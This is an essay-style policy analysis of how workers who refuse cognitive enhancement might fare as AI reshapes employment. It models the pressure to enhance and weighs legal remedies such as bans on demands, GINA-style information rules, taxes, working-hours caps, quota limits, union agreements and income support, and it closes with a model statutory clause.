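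Sometimes the law requires a person to do the job. American airlines, for example, must put at least two pilots on every flight, however good the autopilot becomes. Such rules protect pilots from being replaced by AI, but not from competition with other pilots. If a drug made pilots markedly safer, an airline would have a reason to prefer those who took it, even if autopilots became cheaper, because it would still need pilots.

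Customers may also insist that a person do the work. Concert audiences want to watch someone play, and some musicians take beta blockers to compete for their applause. In other jobs, such as keeping a dying patient company, enhancement would give little advantage because working faster doesn't improve the care. Some audiences even prefer people who haven't been enhanced, which is part of why most sports ban doping.

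### What the employment figures show so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) analysed payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than mainly assisting people.

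The researchers later extended the records to June 2026. They found no sign that AI was destroying jobs across the economy, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. But the gap for the youngest workers had widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The researchers don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause. Part of the gap had opened before generative AI was widespread, it shrinks when they take education into account, and it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys.

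*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a government household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Both findings can be true, because a graduate whom no software firm will hire may be working in a café, so she is missing from the software payrolls but isn't unemployed.

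So far, AI seems to be dividing beginners from experienced workers, if it is dividing anyone. Enhancement looks like a poor way for beginners to catch up. 冷眸 suggests that firms keep senior staff for their knowledge of the organisation and give AI the simple drafts and searches that used to help beginners develop judgement. A stimulant might help a 23-year-old work later into the night, but it can't give her the five years of practice that her employer wants. Applicants also find that interviewers want AI skills, which they can learn without enhancement.

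### A divided workforce or a displaced one

Whether unenhanced workers fall behind enhanced ones depends first on whether employers still need people for the work. Where AI can do the whole job and nobody objects, an enhancement that doubles a worker's output delays job loss by a few months if prices keep falling as Roodman and Bye estimate, or by a year or two on Zhu's central estimate. The claim that people who refuse to merge will lose their place may be true in such jobs, but those who merge would soon lose theirs too.

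A lasting division would require several conditions at once. People must still be needed for the work, either because AI can't do all of it or because the law or customers require a person. The enhancement must make a large difference to the part people do, and some people must be unable or unwilling to use it. In the YouGov survey that Inside BCI describes, only one in five respondents said they would consider a brain chip, so many people would refuse if the enhancement were an implant. Finally, employers must build their workloads around enhanced staff, as in the redrawn airspace. If they don't, unenhanced workers may earn less but can still take part.

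Surgeons, pilots, air traffic controllers and people who check the work of AI fit these conditions best. Several of these jobs are also among those the law is most likely to reserve for humans. A government that reserved them to protect people from AI could therefore create the conditions in which those who refuse enhancement lose out to those who accept it.

If AI came to do nearly all work and few such laws existed, enhanced and unenhanced people alike would have to live on savings, investments or public support. The main economic division would then be between people who own a share of the machines and people who don't. Someone who had accepted an implant to keep her job would be in the same position as a colleague who had refused, but she would still have the implant.

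## Which protections would survive competition

In jobs where employers still need people, a protection for unenhanced workers has to work even though their rivals gain by enhancing. One test is whether it changes that gain or only stops the employer from asking workers to enhance. When Ana and Bea compete for a promotion, each gains V/2 + g − c by taking the drug, where V is the value of the promotion, g is her benefit from being more productive and c is everything she loses by taking the drug. If V is 10, c is 2 and g is zero, each gains 3. A protection removes the pressure to enhance if it lowers V or g, or raises c, until the gain is below zero.

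| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Ban on requiring or requesting enhancement | The penalty for refusing, but not V, g or c |
| Ban on asking who is enhanced | Nothing, if enhanced workers volunteer the answer |
| Ban on using the answer | V, if the employer rewards enhancement itself and not output |
| Prohibition, taxes and licences | Raise c |
| Caps on working hours | Lower V and g for drugs that mainly allow longer hours |
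| Limits on quotas and rankings | Lower V |
| Collective agreements | Let rivals abstain together |
| Accommodation duties | Improve the position of workers who can't safely enhance |
| Income support | Lowers V by making it less costly to lose |

### Bans on demands

Suppose the employer will dismiss anyone who refuses the drug, and losing her job would leave Bea 50 worse off. The promotion is worth 5 to her, and her heart condition raises the drug's burden on her to 9. Taking the drug leaves her 5 + 50 − 9 = 46 better off than refusing, so she takes it despite the danger. If the law bans such dismissals, taking the drug leaves her 4 worse off than refusing, so she refuses. Ana, whose burden is only 2, takes it either way. The ban therefore helps people for whom enhancement is very burdensome, but Bea still loses the promotion.

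A law that only bans employers from demanding enhancement, as most American microchip laws do for chips, still lets willing workers use it. Employers also lose little, because they can still reward higher output. That makes the law easy to pass and gives firms little reason to move abroad or replace workers with machines. But a firm that wants enhanced workers can get around the law by buying the work from contractors and keeping the fastest.

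### Two laws against finding out

Two American laws also limit what employers may learn about workers. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) forbids employers to request, require or buy genetic information, including family medical history, or to use it in decisions about staff. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 places similar limits on lie-detector tests at most private firms.

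Few workers complain under GINA. The EEOC received 201 charges of genetic discrimination in fiscal year 2010 and 361 in 2023, compared with 29,160 charges of disability discrimination in 2023 (EEOC, 2025). Genetic charges jumped from 209 in 2019 to 440 in 2020, but that was still only 0.65% of all charges, according to the EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021). Lawsuits are rarer. Two of the 111 suits the agency filed in fiscal year 2024 included a genetic claim, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *EEOC Recovered Nearly $700M, Prevailed in 97% of Cases in FY 2024*. In 2025 the agency filed only 93 suits in total, a ten-year low according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

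The numbers may be low because employers obey GINA, because few of them wanted genetic information in the first place, or because workers can't tell when an employer has used it against them. The leading settlements mostly concern questions employers asked, which are easier to prove than a hidden motive. The retail chain Dollar General paid $1 million in 2023 to settle genetic and disability claims after it made applicants for warehouse jobs disclose family histories of cancer, diabetes and heart disease.

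A case against a pharmacy called Factor One is closer to enhancement because it concerned workers who refused. The EEOC alleged that the company pressed employees to buy expensive haemophilia medicines from it and dismissed those who refused. Employees who bought the medicines kept their jobs, even if they had worse performance reviews than colleagues who lost theirs. The company paid $515,000 in 2024. The reviews helped expose the company's motive, but if enhanced staff did better work, their reviews would support the employer's defence.

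The polygraph law had a much larger effect. Examiners had been giving more than two million tests a year, and Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, estimated that the ban eliminated 85% of tests. According to the Department of Labor, employers may not suggest a test, accept test results or punish a worker for refusing. The maximum civil penalty is $26,262. The ban has exceptions for security firms, some pharmaceutical jobs and employees whom a firm reasonably suspects of theft or a similar offence.

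The polygraph law is easier to enforce than a rule about enhancement for two reasons. A polygraph test is hard to hide because it needs an examiner and an appointment, whereas a worker can swallow a tablet at home. An employer who can't use a polygraph also has no other direct measure of honesty, but one who can't ask about stimulants can still measure performance by counting sales.

Employers also looked for substitutes. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990) noted that the ban had boosted the market for written honesty tests, and Time's *Honestly, Can We Trust You?* reported the same shift. If a legislature restricted only headsets, employers might likewise switch to pills.

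Areheart and Roberts concede in *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy* that GINA may not have eased people's anxiety about genetic tests, but they value it as a privacy law for employees. Enhancement, however, gives workers a reason to give up that privacy.

### When silence becomes an answer

*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) explains why a ban on asking often fails. People with good news disclose it, and others then assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

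Suppose a bank is barred from asking five analysts for their attention scores, which are 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. It assumes that anyone who stays silent has the average score of the silent group. While all five are silent, that average is 60, so the analysts with 100 and 80 gain by disclosing their scores. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the analyst with 60 discloses too. The average then falls to 30, and the analyst with 40 discloses. The bank now knows the last score without having asked for any of them. If the only question is whether someone uses enhancement, this happens even faster, because once the users disclose, the bank can infer that everyone still silent is a non-user.

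Unravelling can stop early. Before an American law made nutrition labels compulsory, low-fat salad dressings carried them and fattier ones didn't, apparently because buyers couldn't tell how bad an unlabelled dressing was. Social norms can also protect silence. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 college applicants who could choose whether to report their SAT scores. The best scorers did, but women and African Americans were more likely than others to withhold even fairly good scores, perhaps because many considered the test unfair. He doubts that such norms will protect information with much economic value. For some drugs, the criminal law may protect silence more effectively, because a worker who takes modafinil without a prescription has a good reason not to tell her boss.

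Forbidding workers to talk about themselves would violate free speech in the United States, so Peppet favours rules that stop employers from using the information, however they got it. GINA, which Congress debated for over a decade, contains such a rule. The polygraph law does too, so an honest cashier gains nothing by bringing in a polygraph test she passed.

A rule that bars employers from considering whether workers use an enhancement protects those who refuse it best when the enhancement does little for performance. Suppose a manager promotes whoever takes modafinil because he thinks it makes people sharper. Taking it raises Ana's chance of a promotion worth 10 by 50 percentage points, which is worth 5 to her. If the manager may look only at results, the drug raises her chance by about 3.4 percentage points, based on pooled trials of rested people. That is worth 0.34 to her, far less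 than the burden of taking it, which she values at 2, so she stops. But if an enhancement improved her work enough to raise her chance by 50 points, it would still be worth 5 to her under the same rule, because the manager would be rewarding her work.

Workers who want enhancement lose little under a rule against favoring enhanced workers, since they can still enhance and be rewarded for better results. An employer can evade the rule by inventing another reason for promoting an enhanced worker. Unless the law also covers contractors, a firm can openly favor enhanced ones.

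### Prohibition and the size of the fine

A ban on enhancement raises c for everyone. American prescription rules already effectively ban the use of methylphenidate and modafinil for enhancement, and in 2011 Duke University changed its definition of cheating to include unauthorised use of prescription drugs to improve academic performance. Erler expects people to get round a general ban through the black market or with the help of willing doctors.

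To deter Ana, the expected penalty must exceed V/2 + g − c, which is 3 in the basic example. The expected penalty is the chance that someone catches her multiplied by what she then loses. If the chance is 1%, the loss must exceed 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300, or 30 times the value of the promotion. For a promotion worth $100,000 over a career, that means a fine above $3 million. If the drug also brings her a productive gain of 3, the minimum fine doubles.

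One per cent is a reasonable figure. At the 2011 World Championships in Athletics, 0.5% of drug tests were positive. If the tested athletes were typical and the higher survey estimate is right that 43.6% of athletes were doping, a test caught about one doper in 87. On the lower estimate of 21.2%, it caught about one in 42.

No court would fine an analyst $3 million for taking a tablet, and few analysts could pay. Dismissal is a more realistic penalty. If losing the job costs her 50, the chance of detection has to exceed 6%, which requires frequently testing people who have done nothing wrong. False accusations also matter more when detection is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 workers use a drug, and a test catches 1% of users but wrongly accuses one non-user in 1,000. On average, it catches 0.5 users and accuses 0.95 non-users, or almost two innocent people for every user caught.

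Implants are much easier to control than tablets, because a regulator can supervise the few surgeons and manufacturers instead of testing every worker. Some people would travel abroad for the operation, but far fewer than would order tablets by post. A ban on implants for healthy people would therefore be the easiest prohibition to enforce. However, it would also prevent healthy people who want implants from getting them, while a foreign competitor's staff could still have them.

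### Taxes and licences

In *Cognitive Enhancement, Rational Choice and Justification* (2012), the philosopher Veljko Dubljević treated pressure to enhance as a prisoner's dilemma. He concluded that neither prohibition nor an unregulated market would be effective or justified, and looked for a policy between the two. He couldn't put numbers on the dilemma because survey estimates of drug use ranged from 5% to 35%.

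Dubljević (2013), in *Prohibition or Coffee Shops*, sets out an "Economic Disincentives Model". To buy a drug for enhancement, an adult would first pay for a course on its effects and pass an exam. She would also take out extra medical insurance and have a yearly medical test, losing her licence if it showed abuse. The state would limit the manufacturer's profit and add a tax. The money would pay for medical necessities for the worst-off, and then for education. He would allow only slow-release methylphenidate under this system, because he considers amphetamine and fast-release methylphenidate too dangerous.

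He considers tobacco policy in Norway as one model. About half the population smoked in 1973, compared with 19% in 2010. Taxes made up two thirds of the price of a packet, but Norway also banned visible displays of tobacco, so the fall can't be attributed to the tax alone. Smoking also doesn't help workers get promoted, as enhancement might. Erler objects that workers may pay an enhancement tax as an investment in a higher income. A tax high enough to deter them might leave enhancement to the rich.

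In the game's basic example, the tax would have to exceed 3 to stop Ana and Bea from enhancing. A tax of 2 still leaves each with a gain of 1 from enhancing, so both do it, and each ends up with 1 instead of 3 unless the state returns the money. A tax of exactly V/2, which is 5 here, cancels what a worker gains at her rival's expense, so she enhances only if g is greater than c. Unlike a ban, this tax would deter a salesman who only wanted to beat his colleague but not a surgeon whose drug brought large productive gains, since she would pay the tax and take the drug.

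The value of winning, V, differs from job to job. A tax that suits a contest worth $10,000 would barely deter someone competing for a law partnership, and the tax office can't know which contest each buyer is in. The tax also doesn't help Bea, who can't safely take the drug, if Ana's productive gain is large enough to make the drug worth buying anyway.

Hall, Partridge and Lucke (2013), in *Constraints on regulatory options for putatively cognitive enhancing drugs*, raise practical objections. Users could avoid the tax and the course by buying pills diverted from patients. Slow-release drugs may not be safer, since users of the slow-release opioid OxyContin soon learned to extract the active ingredient. A 1971 United Nations convention also requires its members to criminalise non-medical use of amphetamines and methylphenidate. A country could leave the convention and rejoin with a reservation,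 as Bolivia did with a related treaty over coca leaf, but Hall and his co-authors expect strong disapproval. Hall was then a member of the board that monitors compliance with these treaties, so he knew the subject well but wasn't a detached observer.

The exam is the most promising part of the proposal. A rested worker who learned that methylphenidate would probably do little for her might decide against taking it. But the licence could make unravelling worse, because it would give users official proof that they enhance. To prevent this, the state would have to keep licences confidential and forbid employers to consider them.

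### Hours, quotas and rankings

A cap on working hours makes some drugs pointless even if no law restricts them. If a stimulant lets a lawyer work 70 hours a week and nobody may work more than 48, her extra stamina gives her no advantage. The cap doesn't help against a drug that improves the work done in each hour.

The EU's Working Time Directive limits the working week to 48 hours on average. Shorter hours can achieve some of what a wakefulness drug is meant to do, without workers having to take anything. In a small 2009 study of 19 junior doctors in Coventry, England, Francesco Cappuccio and colleagues found that doctors on a 48-hour rota made about a third fewer errors than those on a 56-hour rota.

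The directive's weakness is its opt-out, which lets member states allow individual workers to agree to longer hours. Britain did so from the start. Employers may not penalise anyone who refuses, but in 2003 the European Commission reported that British employers often handed applicants the opt-out form together with the contract, which left them little choice. In a study that year, Catherine Barnard, Simon Deakin and Richard Hobbs found that the directive had done little to change Britain's long-hours culture. The opt-out recreates the enhancement game, except that workers choose whether to sign a form instead of whether to take a tablet. If Ana signs and Bea doesn't, Ana can work longer and win the promotion, although nobody has penalised Bea.

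States may also exempt senior managers and others who control their own hours, and these people often compete hardest. Most self-employed workers are outside the directive too. Road transport shows how to close the gap. EU rules normally limit lorry drivers to nine hours at the wheel a day, whether they are employees or self-employed. A device called a tachograph records the hours, and an inspector can check that record at the roadside much more easily than she can find out which drugs the driver has taken. Foreign drivers on European roads must follow similar rules, but roadside checks can't cover an accountant who works from another continent. Under limits on hours, workers who want to take enhancement drugs still may, but they lose the income from working longer.

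Limits on quotas and rankings change the reward for taking the drug. *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025) describes software that ranks workers in real time and flags those at the bottom for discipline. Someone is always last in such a ranking, so each worker can protect herself only by outranking someone else. A fixed standard removes this motive. Suppose the firm gives Ana and Bea a rise of 5 each for work that both can do without the drug. Each gets 5 without it and 5 + g − c with it, so neither takes it unless her gain from being more productive, g, exceeds the drug's cost to her, c.

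California has limited quotas in warehouses since 2022. Employers must tell workers their quotas in writing, and may not enforce a quota that keeps them from taking rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give the required notice at two warehouses. Amazon disputed the fine and said it doesn't have fixed quotas. A legislature could similarly forbid quotas that workers can't meet without enhancement.

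Employers can avoid a quota rule by paying contractors per task, because a slow contractor simply earns less. Tung and colleagues also describe delivery and taxi apps that lock workers out based on automated scores, so the rule has to cover loss of access to work as well as dismissal. A strict limit on pace also makes human work more expensive than a machine's, so AI could take over the task sooner.

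### Agreements among workers

A union agreement can bind both Ana and Bea, and it works best when violations are easy to see. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979 but exempted players who had already signed contracts, and the last player without a helmet retired in 1997. A workplace agreement against stimulation headsets could make the same exception for existing users. An agreement against pills would need drug tests and would have all the problems of a legal ban.

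Unions can also bargain for a right to refuse. Under the contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, studios may not require writers to use AI software, though writers may use it if the studio consents. But a writer who works faster with AI may still win more commissions, and UNESCO's co-decision rule would not prevent that either.

Some countries, including France, let the government extend a collective agreement to a whole industry. This stops domestic rivals from undercutting it, but foreign rivals still can. If contractors make a similar pact, competition law may treat it as a cartel because they are independent businesses. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that let many self-employed people who work alone bargain collectively over their working conditions. Any such agreement binds a minority who would prefer to enhance, so its legitimacy depends on whether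 they had a fair chance to vote it down.

### The hidden cost of accommodation

Accommodation duties help people like Bea, who can't safely use enhancements. An employer might give her a smaller workload or, as the EEOC notes, move her to a vacant post. But if either costs money, the employer has a reason not to hire her.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist found evidence of this in 2001. After the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect, employment fell sharply among disabled men of working age and disabled women under 40. More disabled people also began receiving benefits then, but this didn't seem to explain the whole fall. The effect looked larger in states with more discrimination charges. It also looked larger in medium-sized firms than in small ones, many of which were exempt from the law.

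Later researchers disputed how much of the fall the act caused. Julie Hotchkiss argued in 2004 that many people who were already out of work had started to describe themselves as disabled, which lowered the disabled employment rate without anyone losing a job. Douglas Kruse and Lisa Schur showed in 2003 that the result depends on how researchers define disability. Christine Jolls and J.J. Prescott compared states that already had similar laws with states that didn't, and found that the duty to accommodate reduced employment at first but that the later decline probably had other causes.

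The risk is therefore real, though smaller than the first study suggested. Two measures would reduce it for unenhanced workers. Employers can't easily reject people who will need an exemption if they can't find out who they are at the interview, and they have less reason to reject them if a public fund pays for the accommodations. Neither measure restricts people who want to enhance. Contractors, however, usually have no right to accommodation.

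### Making it cheaper to lose

Income support narrows the gap between winning and losing by raising what the loser gets. If the loser receives s, winning is worth only V − s more than losing, and the gain from enhancing becomes (V − s)/2 + g − c. With V at 10, c at 2 and g at 0, Ana stops enhancing once s exceeds 6. A smaller payment wouldn't change her choice but would still help Bea, who now gets nothing.

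A government can pay Bea if she loses her job, though none will pay her for missing a promotion. Support after job loss matters more, because the pressure to accept is greatest when refusal means hardship. Danish unemployment insurance replaces up to 90% of previous earnings, but payments are capped, so well-paid workers get a much smaller share and a lawyer would benefit less than a warehouse worker.

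Support that doesn't depend on having been an employee also reaches contractors. It is the only remedy here that still helps workers who lose a client to an enhanced rival abroad or a job to an AI. People can still choose to enhance, though they may pay higher taxes. But a smaller reward for winning also weakens the motive for honest effort, and some winners may leave if a government taxes them too heavily.

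### A model clause

These remedies work better together. A law on employment can't set taxes or benefits, but it can combine the bans on demands and on the use of information with a limit on quotas:

1. "Enhancement" means a drug, device or procedure that acts on a healthy person's brain to improve mental performance. Ordinary food and drink do not count.
2. Nobody who engages a worker, whether as an employee or a contractor, may require, request or reward enhancement, or penalise a refusal.
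3. They may not ask whether a worker is enhanced or take it into account, even if the worker volunteers it. They may compare results.
4. They may not dismiss a worker, or end a contract or access to work, because the worker missed a target that a competent unenhanced person could not safely meet in normal hours. Anyone who raises a target by more than 5% in a year must show that better tools, training or staffing justify the increase.
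5. In an emergency that threatens life, an employer may offer a safe and proven enhancement but may not penalise a refusal. Predictable understaffing is not an emergency.
6. A worker may sue for lost pay and a fixed minimum sum, whether or not she gave in.

The definition covers pills, implants, and headsets that deliver an electric current. It excludes headsets that only monitor fatigue, which fall under privacy and safety law. Everyone remains free to use enhancements.

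Suppose an insurance firm has 40 employees and ten contractors, who each settle about 50 claims a week. A new drug lets people settle 60, and half the employees start to take it. The firm raises the target to 60 and dismisses Rosa, who still settles 50. The firm has to explain the 20% increase because it exceeds the 5% threshold. Rosa wins if nothing has changed except the drug, but the firm will probably win if new software would let an unenhanced person settle 60. The threshold is arbitrary, and an employer could stay below it by raising its target by 4% every year. Rosa could still try to prove that the target had become unreachable, but her evidence would get weaker as fewer unenhanced colleagues remained for comparison.

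The clause protects Rosa's job but doesn't give her an equal chance of promotion, because the firm can still promote her colleague Paul for settling 60 claims. She would have a legal claim if Paul's results were no better than hers and the manager promoted him because he had mentioned the drug.

Samir, a contractor, also settles 50 claims a week. The firm may not end his contract for missing a target of 60. But it pays by the claim, so an enhanced contractor earns 20% more than he does. The firm can also offer her extra work because she is faster. He could sue only if it chose her because she was enhanced. The clause protects him less than it protects Rosa because he isn't guaranteed any amount of work.

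Then a rival opens abroad, in a country with no such law, and requires all its staff to take the drug. Suppose both firms pay each worker $1,000 a week, and a claim costs Rosa's firm $20 in wages and the rival $16.67. If both firms spend another $20 per claim on everything else, the rival's total cost per claim is about 8% lower. Clients who care mainly about price will start to leave Rosa's firm.

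Rosa's government can't enforce the clause against the rival, but it can refuse to buy from firms that require enhancement. It could also restrict imports. The EU's ban on products made with forced labour, which will apply from December 2027, covers goods but not services such as claims handling. Inspectors would also have to find out what a foreign employer demands of its staff, and they could do nothing about a rival whose staff took the drug by choice. If Rosa's firm loses its clients and closes, the clause gives her no claim against anyone, and she will have to rely on income support.
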